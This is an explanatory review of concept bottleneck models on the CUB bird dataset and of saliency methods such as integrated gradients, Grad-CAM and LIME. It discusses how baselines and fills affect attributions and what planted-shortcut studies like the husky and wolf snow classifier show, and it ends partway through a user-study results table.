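# Can saliency maps show where in an image a learned concept comes from? Evidence from bird classifiers and spurious backgrounds

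## Concept scores, saliency maps and the bird dataset

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns a label, such as the species of the bird in it. Nearly all classifiers are now neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose settings, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Even when a network names birds very well, its users may not know what in the photograph led to the name.

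Two common remedies are saliency maps and concept bottleneck models (CBMs). A saliency map is an overlay on the photograph marking the pixels that mattered to the network's output. A CBM is a network that first scores a list of named properties, such as "brown wing" or "spotted wing", and then predicts the species from those scores. Each property is a concept, and its concept score is the number the model outputs for how strongly the concept is present.

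A saliency map can also be drawn for a concept score. The map for "brown wing" should ideally highlight the wing. If it highlights the sky instead, the score may depend on a spurious region, an area of the image that helps prediction in the training data but has no part in what the concept means. In a well-known classifier of huskies and wolves, the spurious region was snow. Whether a saliency map can support this conclusion depends on how the model, the labels and the map each work.

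### Predicting a class through named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the CBM its present form and writes the model as f(g(x)). The input x is the image as a list of numbers, 268,203 for the colour photographs of 299 by 299 pixels that the paper uses for birds. The function g turns x into k concept scores, and f uses those scores to predict the class. Since f receives nothing else, everything the model uses about the image has to pass through the concept scores. An ordinary network can easily be made into a CBM by resizing one layer to k units, one per concept, and adding a penalty during training whenever a unit's output differs from its concept label.

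There are two penalties, or losses, to balance. One, L_C, measures how far a concept score is from its label c, and the other, L_Y, measures how far the final prediction is from the true class y. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training:

- In independent training, g learns to match the concept labels, and f separately learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. Only at test time does f receive the scores that g computes.
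- In sequential training, g learns in the same way, and f then learns from g's scores.
- In joint training, g and f learn together by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)); y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x); cⱼ), summed over the training images.

λ sets how heavily a wrong concept counts relative to a wrong class. The joint model approaches an ordinary classifier as λ goes to zero and the sequential model as λ goes to infinity. For birds, Koh and colleagues use λ = 0.01, which gave the best species accuracy among the settings that kept concept accuracy high.

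The training regime affects what a concept score can come to mean. In independent training, f learns from clean labels but then receives g's imperfect scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) attributes part of independent training's weaker performance to this mismatch, which sequential training removes. In joint training, the species loss also updates g, so the score for "brown wing" can drift towards whatever helps to identify the species. This can lead directly to leakage, where concept scores carry class information beyond what the named concepts express. A later variant, the concept embedding model (CEM), widens the bottleneck by passing f a vector for each concept as well as a score.

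On the bird data, Koh and colleagues report species errors of 24.0 per cent for the independent model, 24.3 for the sequential and 19.9 for the joint, against 17.5 for an ordinary network. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives higher errors for the same designs, about 30 per cent, with accuracies of 70.4 per cent for an independent CBM and 69.9 for a sequential one on the dataset's official split into training and test images. Concept errors were much lower, at 3.1 to 3.4 per cent in all three of Koh and colleagues' models. This is partly because about nine in ten concept labels are "absent", so a model that always gave that answer would be wrong only about one time in ten. But the F1 score, which counts both missed and falsely reported concepts, was 0.92, so the models do predict the labels well.

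These losses don't depend on where in the image a concept score comes from. L_C only compares the score with a label, so a "brown wing" score that is right for every training photograph incurs no penalty, whichever pixels it came from. One reason to expect it to come from the wing is the concept's name. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, hold that a wing concept ought to correspond to the wing in the image. Another is the resemblance to how people identify birds. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, point out that a person may first take in the colour and size of a bird's parts and then use them to decide the species, and a CBM appears to go through the same two stages.

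A concept score can be accurate even if it comes from the wrong part of the image. If brown wings always came with brown heads, a "brown wing" score computed from the head would be right every time. This becomes a problem when the pairing breaks, or when somebody wants to correct the model. Correction is one of the main attractions of a CBM. A birder who sees that the wing is black can overwrite the "brown wing" and "black wing" scores, and f then recomputes the species. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections raised accuracy substantially, most of all in independent models. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can go wrong. If the score for "curved beak" tracks signs of the species elsewhere in the image, f learns to treat it as evidence about the species. Someone who inspects the beak and corrects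 the score then gives f a value that no longer means what it meant in training. The correction works as intended only if the score is grounded, meaning that it depends on the image evidence a person would use for that concept.

High concept accuracy cannot establish where in an image a concept comes from. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that models that learned spurious correlations could still reach high concept accuracy if the set of validation images was skewed.

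### The birds and their two kinds of label

Most experiments on this subject use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues collected the pictures from the photo site Flickr and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to filter and annotate them (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Most species have about 60 photographs, typically around 500 pixels on a side.

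CUB is useful here because each photograph is annotated with a species, a set of concepts, and the locations of the body parts that most of those concepts describe. The concepts are 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the bird. Keypoints mark the locations of 15 parts, and each part is also labelled as visible or not. Each keypoint is the median of five workers' clicks. Wah and colleagues note that other attribute datasets of the time often had no locations.

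CUB marks a wing with a single keypoint and does not record where the wing ends, though it may cover thousands of pixels. Anyone checking a saliency map against the annotated wing therefore has to measure a distance to the keypoint, or draw a circle around it and choose the radius.

The concept labels come in two versions. For the original, instance-level labels, a single worker who was not a birding expert recorded the attributes of the bird in each photograph, so these labels are noisy. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, they labelled all crows as having black wings. They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than ten species after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. The resulting class-level labels are identical for every image of a species, and most later work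 on CBMs trains on them.

The vote gives every bird of a species the same concept labels. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these labels don't fit some images, because a part is hidden or because birds differ by sex or age. Furby and colleagues note that male and female mallards have the same concept labels even though they look quite different. Similarly, a bird photographed with its legs hidden in grass still has its species' label for leg colour, so training rewards the model for a correct leg-colour score that it can only get from something other than the legs. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that recognises the species could reach 100 per cent concept accuracy from a lookup table, without examining the evidence for any concept.

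This does not prove that trained models behave that way. A network might well learn wing colour most easily from the wing. But training on class-level labels does not particularly favour the wing over any other feature that identifies the species. In contrast, radiologists labelled concepts such as bone spurs separately for each knee in the X-rays on which Koh and colleagues also trained CBMs.

Caltech warns on the CUB dataset's page that some of its photographs also appear in ImageNet, the much larger collection on which researchers usually pre-train these networks. A network may therefore have already been trained on some of the test photographs. This mainly raises doubts about reported accuracy, and its effect on where saliency maps highlight an image is less obvious.

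### How attribution methods turn a score into a map

An attribution method assigns each input pixel or region a share in a model's output, and a saliency map displays those shares as an image. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) puts several of these methods into one notation. Each method is applied to a chosen target s(x), a single number that the network computes. For a map of the class, s is the class score f_y(g(x)), and for a map of a concept, it is the concept score gⱼ(x). The formulas are the same in both cases.

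**Plain gradient.** If s were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel counted. A network is not a weighted sum, but very close to a given image it behaves approximately like one. That is the reasoning of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who use the derivative of the score as the weight:

Mᵢ = |∂s/∂xᵢ|

One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels at once. A colour pixel has three values, each with its own derivative, so Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three magnitudes. A bright spot on the map means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. This sensitivity can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score.

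**Input times gradient.** The difference is easiest to see in an example from Ancona and colleagues, a linear forecast of future capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. By the gradient, the second investment matters almost ten times as much. Yet somebody who had put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second would get 1,050 from the first and only 100 from the second. Multiplying each derivative by the input recovers these contributions:

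Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ

In images, this means that a pixel whose value is 0 always gets a share of 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observe in *SmoothGrad* that if 0 encodes black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. The map would miss a black wing for the same reason. The multiplication also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which can make the map look sharper than the underlying derivatives are.

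**SmoothGrad.** Maps of raw gradients tend to look like static. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate at a scale too small to matter. They shifted an image by an amount invisible to the eye and watched the derivatives for a single pixel change markedly along the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the map, repeat, and average:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), with the noise drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

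Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and found little visible gain beyond n = 50. The results look cleaner, but the team judged them by eye, and one of their two criteria was whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. A method can meet this criterion by marking the object even if the network did not rely on it, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to catch a network that relies on the background.

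**Integrated gradients.** A gradient can also be zero at a pixel that determined the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, so the plain gradient and input times gradient both assign x nothing, although raising x from 0 produced the entire score. Concept scores are prone to the same problem when a model converts them to probabilities, because the conversion curve is almost flat near a probability of 0.998.

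The solution of Sundararajan and colleagues is to choose a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of any signal, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the photograph:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 intermediate images.

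The shares add up to s(x) − s(x′), a property called completeness. For a concept score, this sum is the difference between the score on the photograph and the score on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition, and advise users to check that the network's score for it is close to zero. Completeness fixes the total of the shares but not how that total is divided among the pixels.

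**Grad-CAM.** In the networks used for images, the convolutional layers produce stacks of feature maps, coarse grids that keep the rough layout of the picture. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the last of these layers instead of on pixels. For each feature map Aᵏ it averages the gradient of the score over all Z cells of the grid, which gives that map a weight, and then it adds up the weighted maps:

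αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Selvaraju and colleagues say that the target can be any differentiable activation, not just a class score, and a concept score fits that description. The ReLU discards regions that count against the target. In the VGG network, the grid is 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the photograph. On an image 299 pixels wide, one cell spans about 21 pixels, which could be most of a small bird's bill. A cell's value can also depend on pixels far outside its own square. Saralajew and colleagues note that in the networks CBMs are usually built on, a single feature can draw on most or all of the image.

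**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** This method, LRP for short, comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the score itself as the "relevance" of the target unit and distributes that quantity backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In the most common version, a unit i receives from each unit j above it a share in proportion to what i fed into j:

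rᵢ = Σⱼ zⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · rⱼ

Here zⱼᵢ is unit i's activation times the weight that connects it to j, zⱼ is the total input to j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each layer's relevance sums to the original score, apart from what ε and the constant terms absorb. There are other rules for dividing relevance, and users often apply different ones at different depths. Ancona and colleagues proved that this version gives the same map as input times gradient in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, so two maps with different names that agree do not always confirm each other independently.

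Any of these methods can map either a class score or one of the 112 concept scores, but a class map that neatly covers the bird doesn't show that any single concept score depends on the right part. In Koh and colleagues' bird models f is linear, and in the sequential and joint versions it takes the raw concept scores, so the class score is a weighted sum of concept scores, Σⱼ Wⱼgⱼ(x), plus a constant. Its gradient is the same weighted sum of the concept gradients. Integrated gradients are linear too, so a signed class map from either method is the sum of the concept maps weighted by Wⱼ. If a model's "wing" score depended on the head and its "crown" score on the wing, and the two weights were similar, the class map could look much the same as for a model with both scores in their proper places.

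### One score and two different maps

A two-pixel example shows how much a map can owe to its settings. Suppose that a concept score is the product of a wing pixel w and a head pixel h:

s = w · h

In the photograph w and h both equal 1, so the score s is 1. Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) follows the straight line w = h = α as α goes from 0 to 1. The derivative of s with respect to w is h, which equals α on this line, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 0.5. The wing's share is therefore (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the head's is the same by symmetry.

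With the baseline (1, 0), the wing pixel already has its final value, so its share contains the factor (1 − 1) and is 0. For the head, the derivative is w, which equals 1 along the whole line, so the share is (1 − 0) × 1 = 1.

| Baseline (w, h) | Share of the wing | Share of the head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row uses the same model and satisfies completeness. The score depends on the wing, since setting w to 0 lowers it from 1 to 0, but a reader shown only the second row would conclude that the score ignores the wing.

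The baseline (0, 0) treats the two pixels alike, and a result by Sundararajan and colleagues offers some support for using it. They prove that among all methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight line guarantees equal shares to two inputs with interchangeable roles, provided the inputs have equal values in the photograph and equal values in the baseline. But the path is also a choice. If we start at (0, 0) and raise w to 1 before raising h, the whole share goes to the head again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that the total is preserved while the split depends on the baseline and path. Input times gradient needs no baseline, but it gives 1 to the wing and 1 to the head, which adds up to 2 for a score of 1.

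The baseline (1, 0) can arise with real photographs. For a bird with black wings, a black baseline image matches the photograph at the wing. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this situation in photographs of skin, where a black baseline is unsuitable because dark colour is itself a sign of melanoma, and the lesion would receive hardly any attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting that the user must choose, and that choice involves assumptions about what it means for a feature to be missing.

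The choice of baseline matters quite a lot on real photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test on 500 ImageNet pictures using DiffID, a measure of map quality where higher is better. With the same network, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with a uniform image of the average colour, and 0.304, nearly double the black-baseline score, with a blurred copy of the photograph.

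### Three questions inside "localisation"

Researchers who check a concept's saliency map usually measure its localisation, which is how closely the place the map marks matches the annotated place of the concept. If the map for "brown wing" peaks far from the wing keypoint, that alone is not enough to conclude that the model has failed to learn the concept properly. That conclusion depends on three separate questions, none of which can be answered from localisation alone.

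The network determines which pixels the concept score depends on, regardless of any saliency map. In the two-pixel example, the score depends on both pixels. One can investigate this dependence by altering parts of the image and recording the score, although Sundararajan and colleagues caution that the score may drop merely because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

The attribution method and its settings determine whether the saliency map shows that dependence correctly. The baseline (1, 0) shows that a map can fail even for a model simple enough to check by hand. For a large network, the failure is hard to detect. Sundararajan and colleagues write that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished a faulty model from a faulty attribution method, so they used mathematical axioms instead. Smilkov and colleagues leave open whether the speckle in raw gradient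 maps is an artefact or accurately shows scattered pixels that the network uses.

Whether those are the pixels a person would use depends on people and on the concept, so no analysis of the network can settle it. The product score fails this test even if its map is good, because nobody needs to see a bird's head to judge its wing. The keypoint is a reasonable stand-in for where a person would look to judge wing or leg colour, but the CUB labels also include concepts such as the bird's primary colour, for which there is no single part to compare the map with.

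## The husky and wolf classifier that relied on snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies to rely on the wrong part of a photograph, to find out whether people would notice. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so snow alone was enough to separate the two classes.

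The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Its inputs were the outputs of the first max-pooling layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained. Such an early layer mostly responds to colours, edges and textures, so the classifier had little chance of learning the shape of a wolf's head from 20 examples. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

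Ribeiro and colleagues therefore had good evidence, independent of any saliency map, of where the classifier's answer came from. They knew less about which property of the background mattered. Because snow is bright, a map that highlights the ground can't show whether the classifier responds to snow in particular or to anything bright.

### How LIME builds an explanation

The maps in the experiment came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an attribution method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. LIME needs no gradients. It hides parts of the photograph, records how the classifier's output changes, and summarises the changes in a simple formula. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the default settings of the LIME software, which differ in places from the original description. The procedure has five steps:

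1. LIME divides the photograph x into segments, which are patches of similar colour. Garreau and Mardaoui got about 60 per picture on average.
2. It makes altered copies of the photograph, 1,000 by default, each with a random selection of segments hidden under a fill colour. For each copy z, a list z′ of ones and zeros records which segments are visible.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the output f(z), for example the probability of "wolf".
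4. It gives each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Under the software's version of this formula, a copy with half its segments hidden counts about half as much as the untouched photograph, and a copy with nine tenths hidden counts about 2 per cent as much.
5. It fits a weighted sum g(z′) = w · z′ to the recorded outputs by minimising Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))². Ribeiro and colleagues allow only K segments to have a weight other than zero, which makes the fit sparse and the explanation short enough to read. The software fits all the segments and usually displays the five with the highest positive weights.

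Suppose a picture has only two segments, snow and animal, and the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when snow is visible and 0.1 when it is not. Of the four possible copies, the two with visible snow get 0.9 and the two without it get 0.1, whether or not the animal is visible. The formula 0.1 + 0.8 × snow + 0 × animal fits all four exactly, so LIME would highlight the snow and leave out the animal.

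A real classifier's output is rarely an exact weighted sum of the image's segments. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if the output is far from a weighted sum even for images close to the photograph, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. Hiding one segment at a time also won't explain behaviour that depends on the whole image, such as a model labelling every sepia-toned picture "retro".

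LIME treats the classifier as a black box that returns a number, so it could explain a concept score the same way it explains a class probability.

### What the explanations changed

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called one wolf without snow a husky and one husky in snow a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

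Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. Ribeiro and colleagues add that the students who initially named snow also speculated about other patterns, and that the explanations made the students much more certain.

The change is large, but the sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. They report no comparison group that saw the photographs a second time without explanations, so part of the change may come from looking again and hearing the question again. This probably doesn't explain the whole change, since the students could already see the two mistakes the first time, and fewer than half drew the right conclusion.

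The drop in trust is harder to interpret because every student judged the same bad classifier. Without a sound one for comparison, the experiment can't show whether explanations make people distrust bad models in particular or models in general. It also can't show how often classifiers learn such shortcuts on their own, because Ribeiro and colleagues planted this one. It does show that an explanation can reveal a strong, known shortcut to people with some training. A classifier that used both the snow and the animal would be a harder test. Later researchers planted backgrounds under tighter control.

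In the experiment's training images, all of the wolves and none of the huskies were in snow, but retellings often swap the animals. Margeloiu and colleagues, for example, cite the experiment in their 2021 bird study as a precedent for models that rely on spurious regions, and they write that the husky images in the training data were more likely to contain snow. The mix-up is understandable because the photograph that Ribeiro and colleagues printed shows a husky in snow. They printed it as an example of a mistake, in which the classifier labeled the husky a wolf. If the training huskies had been the ones in snow, the snow would have favored the correct label. The swap does not affect the broader point about spurious regions.

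### The colour of a hidden segment

LIME's second step depends on hiding a segment of the image, but an image classifier has no input that means "nothing here". The problem is smaller with text, because words can be deleted. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on book and DVD review classifiers that used at most ten known words per review, and it recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. That result does not carry over directly to photographs, where some colour has to replace the hidden pixels.

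By default, the LIME software fills each hidden segment with the segment's own average colour. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, object that this can fail to hide a segment whose colour is already fairly uniform. A patch of snow, for example, becomes an off-white patch that may still look like snow. If the classifier still responds to it as snow, its output hardly changes and LIME gives the segment almost no weight. In the two-segment example, all four copies would then get 0.9, and the snow and the animal would both get a weight of 0.

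Sokol and Flach demonstrate the problem on a picture of a husky, using a different classifier from the one in the 2016 experiment. This classifier gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83 per cent. When all but one of the segments were covered with their average colours, the probability was still 77 per cent, but when they were covered with black, it fell to 9 per cent.

A larger test suggests that other pictures have the same problem. Sokol and Flach took 100 random ImageNet photographs, divided each into between 5 and 40 segments, and hid more and more of the segments under eight kinds of fill: six fixed colours, random colours and the average colour. The average colour changed the network's output least, and the gap widened as the segments got smaller, since a small patch tends to be nearly uniform already. Sokol and Flach conclude that users should avoid the average colour. They also note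 that it is especially poor at hiding blurred backgrounds, which matters when looking for a spurious background.

A formula from Garreau and Mardaoui shows how the error arises. If the classifier's output is a weighted sum of pixel values, Σ λᵤxᵤ, then LIME's weight for segment J is

w_J = Σ λᵤ(xᵤ − bᵤ), summed over the pixels u in J,

where b is the fill. Take a classifier that simply responds to brightness at the bottom of the picture, and a snow segment there with 1,000 pixels, an average brightness of 0.9 and λ = 0.001 for every pixel. The segment's weight is then 0.9 minus the brightness of the fill:

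| Fill | Brightness of the fill | LIME's weight for the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average colour of the segment | 0.9 | 0 |
| White | 1 | −0.1 |

Filling with the average colour makes the snow disappear from the explanation, although the classifier depends on it. Filling with white makes the snow appear to count slightly against "wolf". A segment that the classifier ignores has λ = 0 throughout and gets a weight of 0 with every fill. In this simple case, a poor fill can therefore hide or distort the effect of snow, but it can't make an ignored segment appear to have an effect.

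The fill acts much like the baseline in integrated gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui show that for sufficiently smooth models, LIME's weight for a segment is close to the sum of the integrated gradients inside it, with the filled image as the baseline. The match is looser for large networks. On Inception v3, the two methods' lists of the top five segments overlapped by 0.35 on average, where identical lists score 1 and random choice would give about 0.05.

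The reassurance about ignored segments is also weaker for large networks. A black or grey patch, unlike anything in ordinary photographs, may affect the output by itself, so a segment's weight can partly reflect the patch that replaced it. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight simple fills on a picture of a band-aid, and none of them led LIME to rank the band-aid first. The outline of a filled segment is also a problem, because it can reveal what was there.

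Their alternative is to have a second network paint in a plausible replacement, which moved the band-aid to first place. On 100 ImageNet photographs, it also improved the average score on a measure of explanation quality from −1.63 to −1.82, where lower is better. Each explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4, and repeated runs agreed slightly less. But explanations score better on this measure when they fit into a small crop that the classifier still recognises, and a spurious background often fills much of the picture. The method may also be poor at hiding snow, because the most plausible replacement for a patch of snow in a snowy scene is more snow.

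None of this casts much doubt on the finding that the 2016 classifier relied on the background. The evidence for that finding is the choice of training photographs and the classifier's answers for 60 further photographs, neither of which depends on LIME. It is also unclear whether the objection applies to the maps the students saw, since Ribeiro and colleagues describe hidden segments as "grayed out" and do not mention average colours. Even if the software did use average colours, which would have made the snow harder to find, the explanations still highlighted it.

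The objection matters more when someone uses LIME to argue that a model does not rely on a spurious cue. If an explanation with the default fill gives the background no weight, the classifier may ignore the background, or the fill may have barely changed it. The same ambiguity would affect the bird concepts, many of which are colours. Filling a brown wing with its average colour leaves a brown, wing-shaped patch, so a "brown wing" score could depend entirely on the wing and still barely change.

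## Tests with planted backgrounds and other known shortcuts

A shortcut is any feature that a model can use the way the husky and wolf classifier used snow, even if the feature has no specific location in the image. If a model depends on a shortcut, its saliency maps should ideally show it. To test this, researchers plant a shortcut in the training photographs, confirm without using saliency maps that the trained model depends on it, and then check whether the maps show it.

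It is easier to confirm a suspected shortcut with a saliency map than to discover one that nobody has thought of. A map can highlight a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, but a slight blur or a change in overall brightness may leave nothing distinct to highlight. A saliency method is also of little use if it highlights the tag whether or not the model relies on it.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

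Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. They pasted all the birds, which came from CUB, onto sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The trained network was 97 per cent accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals, so it had clearly learned the shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues then drew maps with 15 attribution methods for 190 pictures. They compared each map with an ideal one that gives all the importance to the background behind the animal. For this they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, with integrated gradients highest and LIME at 0.59. The other two were versions of SmoothGrad, one squared and one that takes the variance of the noisy gradients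 (VarGrad), and both scored below 0.08.

A second comparison weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background. All 15 methods now scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad rose from near the bottom to first place, which shows that a method's ranking can depend heavily on the choice of ideal map. This test is lenient because each method's output helps define the map it is compared with. A high score mainly means that the method's map of the background changes little when an animal stands in front of it.

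Saliency methods can also give different results for the same model. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) built a classifier with a similar planted background. In one example, integrated gradients marked both the object and the background, while a smoothed and squared variant marked the blue sky.

The 2020 study also tested whether maps help people. Its 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were:

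| Maps shown | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Integrated gradients had come closest to the ideal map, but the people who saw its maps gave both models the same median rating. For all three methods, most participants noticed that the flawed model's maps did not highlight the part they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected a model trained on mislabelled pictures more firmly, mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this reliance on predictions may be specific to dogs, which most people can recognise for themselves.

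The wording of the question matters in such studies. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that users may judge a map "bad" when it correctly marks a shortcut, because they expected it to highlight something else. Asking people to rate the model rather than the map, as the 2020 study did, avoids this problem.

### Tags, stripes and blur

The 2020 SSIM scores came only from the flawed network, so a method that marked the background in every network would have scored just as well. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) included models without such a flaw for comparison. The models estimated age groups from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognised ten dog breeds. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background in one class of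 each dataset.

They checked each model's dependence on the shortcut without using maps. For a shortcut planted in class j, the "spurious score" is

P(the model predicts j once the shortcut is added | it did not predict j before).

A model counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its scores were below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues then compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the shortcut. They treated an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Guided backpropagation, in the last row below, is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

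| Method | Hands, tag: flawed model | Hands, tag: sound model | Dogs, tag: flawed model | Dogs, tag: sound model | Hands, blur: flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag in the flawed models, but they also highlighted it in sound models, where the tag hardly affected predictions. On the dog pictures, the maps from the two kinds of model were nearly indistinguishable, and the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the sound model. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag but also the most prone to false positives. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it.

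The blur covered the background but added no object that a map could pick out. All four methods largely missed it on the hand X-rays, and scores on the dog pictures were only slightly higher, from 0.29 to 0.35. As with the bright snow, even a map that marks the right area can't show which property of that area the model responds to. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note this limit in *Attention IoU*.

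Even the tag results depend on the user already suspecting the tag, because the user has to choose a picture that contains it and request the map for the class it supports. Adebayo and colleagues tested what a user without this suspicion would see by comparing maps from flawed and sound models on pictures without the shortcut. If the maps look the same, the user can't tell from them that a model is flawed.

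On hand X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps of the flawed and sound models were alike, with an SSIM of 0.75. For the other three methods, the SSIM was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the study's own rule of thumb. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that none of the methods would reveal a tag the user didn't already know about. The scores alone don't establish this, but it is plausible because a user rarely has a sound model to compare with, and a map can't mark a tag in an image that doesn't contain one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, argues instead that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of explanation do so.

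### Users with and without a warning

The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group that the dog-breed classifier might rely on shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. One alternative, TCAV, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user has chosen, such as "hospital tag". The other lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The median ratings, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

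| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

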